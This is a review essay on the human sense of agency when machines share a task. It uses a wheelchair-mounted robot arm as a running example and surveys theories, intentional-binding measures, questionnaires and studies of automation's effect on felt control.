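# Feeling in control and getting the task done: the sense of agency in human-AI collaboration

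## What it means to feel in control

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People usually barely notice it when they type, walk or pour coffee, and it becomes obvious mainly when it breaks down. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) quotes a patient with schizophrenia who recognised the hand picking up a pen as their own but denied controlling it. Disorders of this kind drew neuroscientists to the subject. Software designers became interested for a different reason. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) points to an established rule of interface design that users should feel in charge of the system. This rule is harder to follow when the machine performs part of the action.

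Suppose a woman who has lost most of the use of her arms wants a drink. She uses a joystick to steer a robot arm mounted on the side of her wheelchair. The arm can move and turn in more ways than the joystick can, so she reaches for the cup in stages, switching the joystick from one set of movements to another. This is teleoperation, or direct control with no automatic help. It works, but slowly. When she turns the help on, software predicts that she wants the cup and combines its own command with hers, which roboticists call shared autonomy. Now when she pushes the joystick straight ahead, the gripper moves ahead but also drifts left, toward the cup. She gets her drink sooner, but she has also seen the arm make a movement she did not command.

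*Control Without Control* (2026), a paper on autonomous assistive robots, observes that earlier work largely focused on building autonomy and evaluating task performance, and rarely asked how users perceived the interaction. This omission could matter because, as Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) argue in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, people who feel little agency over a device may misuse or abandon it. *From abandonment to adoption*, on technology for blind and low-vision users, cites research from the 1980s and 1990s that put the overall abandonment rate for assistive devices at around 29 per cent, but calls that literature limited and outdated. The figure covers abandonment for any reason, so the link to felt control is plausible but remains conjecture.

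### Six things to measure in one reach for a cup

Researchers have used the word "agency" to mean several things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction. Those papers used the word for the experience of causing an outcome, material influence over a situation, and the sense that an outcome fits one's values, and few gave a specific definition. A stricter definition is more useful for assistive machines.

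| Term | Meaning | In the case of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Performance, scored without asking the user | Whether the gripper reached the cup, how fast, by how long a path |
| Felt control | What the user experiences or reports | Her answer when someone asks if the arm moved as she wanted |
| Actual control | How far the user's choices change what happens | Whether a different push on the stick would have sent the arm elsewhere |
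| Workload | The effort the user feels the task demands, usually scored with the NASA-TLX questionnaire | How tiring she found the steering |
| Satisfaction | How pleased the user is with the device after using it | Her rating of the help at the end of a week |
| Preference | The option the user picks when free to choose | Whether she leaves the help on |

Collier and colleagues tested a situation close to the cup case, in which 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can of tomato paste. They set the machine's share of the steering at five levels, from none to all of it. With more help, the gripper tended to take a shorter path, and participants rated their own control lower. Longer paths went with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.52). The amount of help varied between trials and could have affected both path length and ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that clumsiness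 makes people feel in control. In some trials with a lot of help, people took a nearly direct path and still rated their control above the neutral point. Collier and colleagues also warn against applying the result directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

Their set-up shows that actual control comes in parts. Even when the machine did all the steering, participants decided when the arm moved and how fast, because it moved only while they pushed the stick and the push set its speed. Felt control need not match actual control. Moore gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings, which people keep pressing even though most do nothing because a timer runs the lights. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a paper on creative AI tools, makes the general point that nobody can calculate felt agency from the division of labour between user and machine.

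People do not always prefer the robot help that takes the least effort or performs best. In a three-week study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control of an assistive arm with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but manual control got the higher mean satisfaction score. In a study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall, also cited by Collier and colleagues, users adjusted the help to their own taste and chose settings that performed below the optimum, even after they had tried the optimum. How much control a robot lets people feel does not determine their preference either. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants reported a strong sense of agency over a household robot that they had programmed themselves, although it then acted alone. When the task was making a snack for a child with allergies,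 their preference shifted towards robots that gave priority to the user's control.

We can distinguish the other pairs without an experiment. Our user may have complete control and still knock the cup over. She may find the help fast but exhausting, because she has to watch for wrong guesses. She may also be content with it on ordinary mornings but switch it off when her grandchildren visit.

### The comparator model

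The best-known explanation of the sense of agency comes from research on how the brain controls movement. In the cup case, the woman intends the gripper to move forward, and her motor system turns that intention into a command to the muscles of her hand, which pushes the stick. Her brain uses a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to predict that she will feel the stick give way and see the gripper advance. It then compares this prediction with what she actually feels and sees. If they match, she feels that she moved the gripper. If they don't match, for example because the gripper drifts left, that feeling weakens or disappears.

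Several findings fit this account. A touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves. Limerick and colleagues describe a joystick experiment in which the cursor moved at an angle to the participant's movement. When the angle exceeded about 50 degrees, participants attributed the cursor's movement to someone else.

The comparator model fits a robot arm less neatly than it fits a hand. *Sense of Agency for Movements* (Christensen and Grunbaum, 2018) separates agency over one's own movements from agency over events in the environment, and argues that the model grew out of studies of sensations tied closely to movement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) illustrates the difference with a member of a firing squad, who knows whether he pulled the trigger but may doubt whether his bullet hit anyone. Similarly, the woman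 with the joystick is sure she moved her hand, but the help she receives puts in question whether she moved the gripper.

Collier and colleagues assume that users expect the arm to obey the stick, however much assistance is turned on. But if a few weeks of practice taught a user to expect the drift to the left, her prediction would include it, and the comparator model would no longer predict a loss in her sense of agency.

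### Inferring that one did it

In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) claim that people cannot directly observe how their actions come about. People notice a thought, then an act, and infer that the thought caused the act, much as they infer that one billiard ball moved another. In their example, someone looks at a tree branch on a windless day and thinks that it is about to move, and it moves. A little later the same thing happens again. That person would start to feel responsible for the branch's movement. The feeling depends on three conditions, which Wegner and Wheatley call priority, consistency and exclusivity: it would not arise if the branch had moved before the thought, if something else had moved instead, or if a lumberjack were shaking the tree.

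They tested priority by having a student and a confederate of the experimenters hold one computer mouse together. The pair moved a cursor over a picture of small toys, stopping about every half minute, and the student rated how much he or she had intended each stop. On some trials the confederate forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard its name over headphones at a set time before or after the stop. When the word came one or five seconds before the forced stop, students reported about as much intention as for stops they had been free to make, and more than when it came thirty seconds before or one second after. The evidence is somewhat thin, because the confederate often failed to force the stop and each time point has data from only 27 to 40 of the 51 students.

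People can also lose the sense of agency over their own actions when exclusivity is lacking, that is, when someone else could seem to be the cause. Wegner and Wheatley report a study by Wegner and Fuller in which students answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while another person's fingers rested on theirs. The students believed they were picking up that person's tiny muscle movements, but the other person had heard no questions. The students answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly and gave the other person 37 per cent of the credit.

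The theory's explanation of success is its most useful part for assistive machines. People generally picture what they attempt going well, so a success matches the thought they had beforehand and a failure does not. According to the theory, a good result therefore strengthens their sense of having done it themselves, whatever produced it.

### Feeling and judgement

In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed dividing the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective sense a person has while acting. The judgement of agency is the considered answer a person gives when asked who caused or controlled an outcome. Moore gives an example in which the two differ. A person alone in a room does something that has an unexpected result. The person senses that something is off, but still concludes "that must have been me", since nobody else was there.

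Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013) use this division in *The experience of agency* to argue that each of the older theories is incomplete. A comparator might produce a feeling, but it cannot produce a belief about who did what, because such beliefs also draw on context and background knowledge. Wegner's inferences can produce the belief, but they come too late to produce the feeling. A moving animal has to continuously distinguish the sensations it causes from all others, and crickets do this, presumably without any concepts. Synofzik and colleagues also think the comparator only partly explains the feeling. They argue that the brain combines several cues, weighting each by its reliability. The internal prediction is usually the best cue, but the visible result counts for more when that prediction is weak or noisy.

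In the cup case, the woman's feeling of control may dip as the gripper drifts, yet a minute later she may sincerely say that she fetched the cup herself. Or the help may be so smooth that she doesn't notice it until a technician tells her how much of the steering the software did. Direct evidence on how the levels interact is scarce. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review, identified only one experiment on the question, which found that the levels could diverge.

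### When the machine corrects the user

The theories disagree about how a user's sense of agency changes when software redirects her push towards the cup she wants. Under the comparator model, she loses some sense of agency if the movement she sees differs from the one she predicted, and getting the cup does not restore it. Under the inferential account, her sense of agency increases because the help makes the outcome match her prior thought more often. This increase depends on her not attributing the outcome to the software, which she may do if she knows about it. Under the two-level account, either result is possible, depending on whether researchers measure the feeling or the judgement of agency and on how reliable her predictions were.

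Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested the comparator account against the inferential account. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, the computer silently ignored many of the key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square, which reduced the students' actual control. When the dot responded with a lag of 400 or 700 milliseconds, this help made the students faster, and they felt more in control. At a lag of 100 milliseconds, it changed neither their times nor their ratings of control.

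This result supports inference, but the conditions favored it. The lag had disrupted the students' predictions, and nobody had told them about the help, so they had no obvious other cause to credit. Collier and colleagues' participants knew that a machine was helping, had to judge how much, and watched the arm throughout, which may be why they felt less in control. Knowing about the help cannot be the whole explanation, however. Wen and colleagues cite work by Metcalfe and Greene in which people's ratings of their own agency followed their performance even when they knew that outside factors had largely improved it.

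Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, doubt that the sense of agency requires prediction. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants made a quick pen stroke at a target on a screen, with their arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but sometimes the colour was false. Participants rated their control over the colour higher when it was green. Whether the stroke had actually hit the target made little or no difference, even when it had missed by a wide margin. Schreiner and colleagues conclude that people compare the result with their goal, but concede that a tendency to take credit for good outcomes would produce the same ratings. Their participants also could not see the movement, whereas the woman in the wheelchair sees all of it. If her goal includes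 the path as well as the cup, the drift to the left will reduce her sense of control on this theory too.

Both experiments relied on ratings, which record a judgement but don't show how in control people felt while the dot or the pen was still moving. To study that feeling, researchers use indirect signs such as intentional binding, the tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

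## Measuring the sense of agency: time judgements and questionnaires

A person's rating of control can depend on how well the task went and on what they believe about the machine. Wolpe and Rowe (2014), in *Beyond the "urge to move"*, prefer indirect measures for reasons like these, especially with patients. For example, people with schizophrenia credit themselves with causing too many events, but they also tend to jump to conclusions from little evidence, so a high rating could come from a hasty judgement rather than a changed sense of agency.

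The most common indirect measure uses time judgements. Participants estimate when something happened or how long it took, without being asked about control, and researchers infer the sense of agency from errors in these estimates.

### The Libet clock

*Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) traces the method to the 1880s, when Wilhelm Wundt had people report where a clock hand was when they heard a click. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues used a fast clock to study when people become aware of intending to move. The version that measures binding has four blocks of trials. In each block the participant watches a hand circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds.

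- **Action alone.** She presses a key whenever she likes and nothing follows. She reports where the hand was when she pressed.
- **Tone alone.** She does nothing. The computer plays a tone at an unpredictable moment, and she reports where the hand was when she heard it.
- **Action with tone, judging the action.** Each key press produces a tone 250 milliseconds later. She reports where the hand was when she pressed.
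- **Action with tone, judging the tone.** The events are the same, but she reports where the hand was when she heard the tone.

The clock hand starts from a random position and keeps turning for about two seconds after the event, so the participant can't read the answer off a stopped clock. Experimenters also ask her not to decide in advance where the hand will be when she presses.

On each trial, the judgement error is the reported time minus the actual time. A positive error means that she placed the event too late. Researchers average the errors in each block and calculate three quantities:

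- action binding = mean error for the action with a tone − mean error for the action alone
- outcome binding = mean error for the tone alone − mean error for the tone after an action
- total binding = action binding + outcome binding

The order of subtraction differs so that both parts are positive when the action and the tone move towards each other. Some papers report the tone shift with the opposite sign.

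An invented participant judges that she pressed a key 5 milliseconds later than she did when nothing follows the press, and 22 milliseconds later when a tone follows, so her action binding is 22 − 5 = 17 milliseconds. She judges the tone to be 12 milliseconds late when it comes on its own and 30 milliseconds early when her key press produces it, so her outcome binding is 12 − (−30) = 42 milliseconds. Her total binding is 59 milliseconds. The perceived gap between the press and the tone gives the same total. The actual gap is 250 milliseconds. With the errors she makes when each event occurs alone, she would perceive it as 257 milliseconds (250 + 12 − 5), but she perceives it as 198 (250 − 30 − 22), which is 59 milliseconds shorter.

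These amounts are tiny. On a clock this fast, one minute mark is about 43 milliseconds, so her action binding is less than half a mark and shows up only in an average over many trials.

### Estimating the interval

The shorter procedure uses no clock. The participant presses a key, a tone follows after a delay, and she types how many milliseconds she thinks passed between them. In a variant, she holds down a key for as long as the gap seemed to last. For comparison, she also judges the gap between two tones that the computer plays without a key press from her. Binding is her mean estimate for the two tones minus her mean estimate for the key press and the tone.

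Suppose the real gap is 400 milliseconds, and she estimates 360 for two tones and 310 when she presses the key. She underestimates the second gap by 90 milliseconds, but only 50 count as binding, because she underestimates the gap by 40 even without a key press. Some researchers skip this comparison and treat the whole underestimate as binding, a mistake that *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) criticises.

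Interval estimation leaves the participant's eyes free, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the tone has shifted. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), which applies these methods to people who have a computer act for them, describes the clock method as highly robust and the interval method as less detailed. In *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (2022), Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues say the clock method regularly takes more than 20 minutes per condition and can't be built into tasks made of many actions, such as typing.

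### The original experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, ran the clock procedure with nine participants, in blocks of 40 trials. They compared key presses with involuntary twitches of the right hand, caused by a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls the hand. In both cases, a tone followed 250 milliseconds later. As a control, they also gave the pulse 7 centimetres further back, where it made an audible click but no twitch. The table gives the shifts relative to blocks in which each event occurred alone.

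| What came before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click without a twitch | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

The perceived times of the key press and its tone shifted toward each other, while those of the twitch and its tone shifted apart by almost as much. Haggard and colleagues concluded that a specific brain process, which they named intentional binding, ties intentional actions to their effects. They speculated that the twitch and its tone shifted apart because an opposite process separates events that a person could not have caused.

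They also considered whether attention could account for the shifts, since people tend to perceive an event earlier when they attend to it. Recent estimates put this effect at about 12 milliseconds, which they thought was much too small to explain the shifts. That argument is stronger for the tone, which shifted by 46 milliseconds, than for the key press, which shifted by 15. Their better argument is that the click, which also came before a tone, produced no binding.

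In a second experiment, twelve students pressed a key and judged when a tone came. When every tone in a block came 250 milliseconds after the key press, their judgements were 97 milliseconds earlier than for a tone on its own. This shift fell to 35 milliseconds when the delay was 450 milliseconds, and to 11 milliseconds when it was 650. When the three delays came in random order, the shift was only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and disappeared at the others. A robot arm that responds late or irregularly could therefore reduce binding, whether or not its software is helping.

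Later experiments linked binding to both main theories of agency. Moore and Obhi describe one in which Haggard and Clark used a magnetic pulse to trigger a finger movement that the participant was about to make. The key press and the tone still occurred, but binding weakened, as the comparator model would suggest. In another experiment, by Moore and Haggard, a key press produced a tone only half the time, so participants could not predict it. They still judged the press to have happened later when a tone followed. The tone must have changed the perceived time of an action that was already over, which fits an inference after the event. Moore and Obhi call the evidence for a link between binding and agency compelling, but concede that nobody fully understands the link.

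### Does binding require an intention?

Binding might have little to do with agency. According to Buehner, people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, and a voluntary action is just one kind of cause. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) summarise two of his findings in *Intentional binding*. He and Humphreys found no binding when an intentional action did not cause the later event. In a later study, he found binding when the cause was a mechanical device.

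Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tested this idea in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recorded virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. A tone followed, and they estimated the delay. Pressing the button shortened the perceived delay compared with seeing it move by itself, which is the usual result, but watching the recorded hand shortened it just as much. In a follow-up experiment, however, participants reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched the hand. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the brain was combining sight, touch and sound into a single causal event. They said that researchers should show an effect beyond that of this combining before linking binding to agency.

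Wiesing and Zimmermann looked for such an effect in three experiments with 26 people each, and found one every time.

| Mean estimate of the delay | Pressed the button | Watched a recorded hand | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Experiment 2 | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Experiment 3 | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

The third experiment copied the original most closely, and even replayed each participant's own recorded hand movements. Pressing the button still shortened the perceived delay by about 32 milliseconds compared with watching the hand, and watching the hand made no difference compared with seeing the button move alone. This is the best evidence here that binding needs more than a visible cause. Wiesing and Zimmermann could not explain why Suzuki and colleagues got a different result. They had expected people's tendency to pull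 their estimates towards the average delay to explain it, but their data did not support that. They now suspect that the hand-tracking device in the original study was imprecise.

But their experiments don't isolate intention. People who pressed the button also moved their arm and knew when the press was coming, while people who watched the hand sat still and waited. Either difference could alter time perception.

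Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, designed two experiments to remove this confound. In the first, 40 people either pressed a key that turned a small picture yellow or watched a picture appear and turn yellow on its own. They then held down the space bar for as long as the delay before the colour change had seemed to last. They underestimated the delay by 149 milliseconds after pressing the key and by 79 milliseconds after watching, which gives an ordinary binding effect of 70 milliseconds.

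In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the key again turned a white picture yellow. In the other, the picture had been changing colour at random all along, so the change after the press looked as though it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible for the colour change only in the first condition, yet they underestimated the delay between the press and the change by 131 milliseconds in the first and 143 in the second. The binding effect had gone, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the conditions by about seven to one. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the time between any events that seem to belong together.

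In both conditions, a key press reliably came before a colour change. Defenders of binding as a measure of agency could argue that the immediate feeling of agency may respond to that regularity, while the considered judgement takes account of all the other colour changes. If so, the two-level account of agency would predict equal binding and unequal ratings.

This reply doesn't work against *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024), which compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events, and made all three about equally predictable. Someone whose finger is moved passively issues no motor command, so on the comparator model they should lack even the immediate feeling of agency. Yet people judged the delay to be no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. They judged it to be shorter after either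 kind of movement than after an external event. Kong and colleagues attribute binding to the combination of sensory signals and the prediction of when events will occur.

The evidence is still mixed. In a conference presentation on eye movements, Huestegge and Gutzeit described an experiment in which people looked at pictures that then changed colour. Some believed their gaze caused the change, and others did not. Binding appeared only for changes people thought they had caused, and only with a sufficiently sensitive measure. But these beliefs were about causation, so Buehner could accept this result too.

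Gutzeit and colleagues mention a compromise they credit to Hoerl and colleagues, in which causation produces binding and agency is a special case of causation. This seems the most reasonable reading for now, and it means that a change in binding does not by itself show a change in the sense of agency.

### Recent problems with time judgements

Research from 2025 and 2026 has added practical doubts to the theoretical ones. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) recruited 210 people online and kept data from 136. Some pressed a key that made an on-screen button go down after a delay, while others only watched a sequence of events. Half the groups typed their estimate of the delay, and half reproduced it by pressing a key twice. The two methods gave different and often opposite patterns across seven delays between 0.2 and 2.6 seconds. Whether pressing appeared to shorten time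 more than watching depended on the method and the delay. Silver and colleagues warn that the method alone could make binding appear or disappear online.

Laboratory methods also give inconsistent results. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite work by Siebertz and Jansen in which binding measured with the clock did not correlate with binding measured by interval estimates. Silver and colleagues cite findings that the speed of the clock hand changes the amount of binding, and that action binding and outcome binding do not correlate with each other. If action and outcome binding are separate processes, total binding is the sum of two different things.

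A failure to find binding is also hard to interpret. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), a virtual-reality study with 34 people, found that delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds seemed shorter after passive actions than after active ones, the reverse of the usual effect. It inferred that participants had no implicit sense of agency. That follows only if binding is a valid measure of agency, and the result could equally be evidence that it isn't.

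The two kinds of measure may also diverge during learning. People who perform better usually report more agency, but *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding falls as people learn a task. Someone practising with a new robot arm could therefore report more control each week while their binding shrank. The measures do sometimes agree. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* (2026) found that both fell when people gazed into a mirror to induce dissociation, a sense of detachment.

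### Questionnaires

Some questionnaires about agency cover a person's life in general, and others cover what just happened. The Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal and colleagues, 2017) is general. It has a positive part, about being in control of one's actions, and a negative part, about lacking that control. In *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression*, Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2024) added the positive score to the reversed negative score, so a higher total means a stronger sense of agency. The scale's designers wanted to measure the sense of agency separately from whether people reach their goals.

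Vogel and colleagues gave the scale to about 80 people, roughly half of them in hospital with major depression. People with more severe symptoms scored lower, and symptoms accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation in scores among patients and 11 per cent among the other participants. People who expected their own actions to succeed scored higher. These patterns suggest that the scale measures a real difference between people, although the researchers used an unvalidated German translation. The scores did not correlate with binding in an interval-estimation task that the same people completed.

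Most experiments on technology instead use a few questions about the task. Collier and colleagues note that robotics researchers sometimes write their own. The wording varies more than the shared label "sense of agency" suggests:

- Bergström and colleagues had people rate the statement "It felt like I was in control of the movements during the task".
- They also asked how much it felt as though pressing or tapping had caused a spacecraft on the screen to shoot.
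- Gutzeit and colleagues asked how responsible people felt for a colour change.
- Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, asked how confident people were that their key presses had produced the tones.

All these questions may get much the same answer when a person presses one key and hears one tone, but the answers can differ with an assisted robot arm. The woman reaching for her cup knows that the gripper moved because she pushed the joystick, so she would rate causation high. She might rate her control over the movements low because the gripper drifted left. If it knocked the cup over, she might deny any responsibility. Two studies of the same arm could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they asked different questions.

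### Do the measures agree?

If time judgements and ratings both measured the sense of agency, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the other. Dewey and Knoblich tested this with 78 people. They also included another common indirect measure, sensory attenuation, which is the tendency to perceive the results of one's own actions as weaker.

In the test of attenuation, participants compared the loudness of two tones. The participant's own key press produced the first tone in some trials, and the computer produced it in others. In the test of binding, participants pressed a key, heard a tone 200, 400 or 1,200 milliseconds later, and reproduced the delay. They also reproduced the delay between two tones from the computer. After each block of key presses, they rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that they had produced the tones.

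Binding was clearly present in the group as a whole, but it hardly correlated with ratings from the same task (0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none statistically significant). Binding did not correlate significantly with attenuation either (0.13 to 0.25), and attenuation did not correlate with ratings from its own task (0.17). Random error in the binding scores can't easily explain all this, because binding at one delay correlated well with binding at the others (0.41 to 0.72). Dewey and Knoblich concluded that the measures probably reflect different processes, and advised against using either indirect measure as a substitute for ratings.

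The study could have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.3 because it had too few participants to detect one. It was also obvious who had produced the tones, and most people gave fairly high ratings, which left less room for a correlation. Attenuation appeared only in participants who had done the binding task first. Dewey and Knoblich thought the measures might correlate more strongly in a more ambiguous situation, or with the clock instead of reproduced delays.

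Their study also compared different people, whereas a study of assistance usually compares the same person under different conditions. A robot's help could change two measures in the same way even if people who scored high on one did not score high on the other. For example, one person may use the top of every rating scale.

Implicit and explicit measures can also change in different directions within the same person. In *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* (Moore, Middleton and colleagues, 2012), 20 people pressed a key that produced a tone half the time. After several presses in a row had produced tones, action binding grew stronger, but people's stated expectation of another tone tended to fall, in line with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of luck must end. This is weak evidence about agency, because participants predicted the next tone and never rated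 their control, and their predictions did not fall consistently.

A study by Obhi and Hall, which Dewey and Knoblich describe, comes closer to the situation of someone who moves with a machine's help. One participant started a movement that passively carried a second participant along. Both showed binding, but only the one who had started the movement reported a sense of agency. If researchers had relied on binding alone, they would have wrongly concluded that the second participant also felt a sense of agency.

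### When a good score feels like control

Ratings have a different weakness, which Bergström and colleagues found by comparing three simple ways of giving a command. A person could press a button, tap a touchpad or tap their own forearm, where a sensor picked up the tap. The first experiment used the Libet clock, and the researchers analysed data from 21 people. Mean total binding was 96 milliseconds for the skin, 54 for the button and 41 for the touchpad. Binding was significantly different for the skin than for either device, but the two devices did not differ significantly from each other. Coyle and colleagues had found similar figures for skin and button in an earlier experiment.

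The researchers took the higher binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. On the account that Suzuki and colleagues favour, the binding could instead be higher because a tap on the forearm is felt in the arm as well as in the fingertip, which gives the brain more sensory signals to tie to the sound.

In the second experiment, 42 people used each input for three minutes to play a game in which they shot at passing UFOs. They then answered questions about control, effort and usability. The skin scored higher than the touchpad on all three questions about control, but it did not score higher than the button on any of them, and people rated their overall degree of control higher with the button. The ratings therefore did not follow binding, since the skin would then have scored higher than both devices.

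Performance may explain the difference. Players hit 92 per cent of their targets with both the skin and the touchpad, and 96 per cent with the button, or about three fewer misses per game. Players with higher hit rates also rated their control higher, a weak but significant correlation of 0.22. Reaction times showed no such correlation. The game displayed the hit rate but not the reaction time, so players may have been responding to the success they could see. Bergström and colleagues conclude that other qualities of the experience, such as performance, affect ratings of control.

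The conclusion is tentative. Different people took part in the two experiments, so nobody could check whether the players with the strongest binding also felt most in control. The button was familiar and easy to use, and either quality could have raised the ratings. But the pattern fits Metcalfe and Greene's work, in which ratings of agency also followed performance.

Spillover is a serious problem for research on assistance because assistance is meant to improve performance. If a robot arm's software helps a user reach a cup more often, her ratings of control may rise because she is pleased with the result, even if each movement feels less like her own. A single rating after the task would combine the two effects and could show no change.

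### Choosing measures for a study of assistance

Suppose researchers want to know whether the software on the wheelchair-mounted arm weakens its user's sense of agency. Binding would be difficult to measure while she steers, because steering is continuous and the procedure needs one action followed by one distinct event. The researchers could instead test a single step, such as pressing a button that closes the gripper with a click. She would have to make the same press with and without the software's help, and the click would have to follow after the same predictable delay. Otherwise, a difference in binding might only reflect lag. Even then, the result would only show how close together in time she perceives the press and the click, so the researchers would also need her ratings to claim that she felt less in control.

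Ratings are the more direct evidence if the questions are specific. After each reach, the researchers could ask separately whether the gripper moved as she wanted, whether she felt she had caused it to reach the cup, and how much of the steering she thought the software had done. They should record success without asking her, and compare assisted and unassisted reaches that went equally well. They could also stop some reaches halfway and ask about control before she knows the result. Her answer would then be about the movement and less influenced by whether she got her drink.

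The Sense of Agency Scale would suit a longer study. It could show whether two groups of users differed at the start, or whether someone's general sense of agency changed over months of living with the arm. It would be little use for comparing two settings in one afternoon, because its questions are not about the arm.

All these methods require interrupting the user or waiting until she has finished. Collier and colleagues know of no way to estimate the sense of agency while someone is steering, so they propose using the disagreement angle as a stand-in, which software can calculate as the arm moves. None of these methods measures actual control, which needs a separate test.

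## How computer assistance raises or lowers the sense of agency

In some experiments on computer assistance, people felt less in control as the machine did more of the task, while in others they felt more in control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) says this apparent contradiction arises because automation can take control away from people while improving their performance.

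Their remark suggests that help has two opposing effects on the sense of agency. It lowers a person's sense of agency by creating a mismatch between the movement she commanded and the one that occurs, as the comparator model predicts, and raises it by bringing her closer to her goal, as the inferential account predicts. Whether she feels more or less in control overall depends on which effect is larger. This explanation would be hard to defend if help that changed the movement without improving the result raised the sense of agency, or if help that improved the result without a noticeable mismatch failed to raise it.

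### Losing agency by having less to do

In 2012, Coyle and colleagues studied people who clicked on a target with a mouse while the computer helped them aim. A tone followed each click after a random delay, which participants estimated. According to a review by Limerick, Coyle and colleagues, participants still showed intentional binding with mild help, but binding dropped significantly with medium and high help. Participants knew that the amount of help varied, and binding dropped even though the computer correctly carried out what they intended. The account can explain this if most people can already hit a target with a mouse, because the help would then have changed their movements but done little to improve their success.

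Kumar and Srinivasan ran a similar experiment, also described by Limerick and colleagues, in which people aimed with a joystick and pulled a trigger. The computer left them low, medium or full control over the aiming. Binding fell as the computer did more of the aiming, but only when people missed the target, which is what the account predicts if success offsets mismatch. However, the experimenters did not decide which trials would be hits, so hits and misses may have differed in other ways, such as how closely people paid attention.

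*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known loss of agency from computer assistance, in a flight simulator experiment. It tested 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying. Participants watched their aircraft follow a route until another aircraft appeared in the way. The four levels of automation differed in how they divided the next steps between the participant and the computer: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it.

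| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets the wheel | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three steps | Person | Person | Person |
| Decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, reporting whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated the delay. Under full automation they did not press the button, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound that marked when the computer engaged the command. After each block of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3.

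With each step that the computer took over, the delay seemed longer to participants and their ratings fell. The two measures were strongly correlated within individual participants (an average of −0.84), although each correlation rests on only four data points. At the shortest delay, automation did not significantly affect the time estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

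The ratings are weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice several different conditions tend to rate them differently, even when they feel equally in control. Using four levels of automation and a scale from 0 to 3 makes this likely. The participants were also right to say that they had caused less of the manoeuvre, since they had done less of it.

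Mismatch can't explain the result, because at the first three levels participants pressed the same button, the aircraft took the heading they had engaged, and the same kind of message followed after the same delays. The levels differed only in how much of the work participants did before the press. Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency. The account therefore needs to cover more than mismatch, since a machine can weaken a person's sense of agency by making her choices for her, even if it carries out every command she gives.

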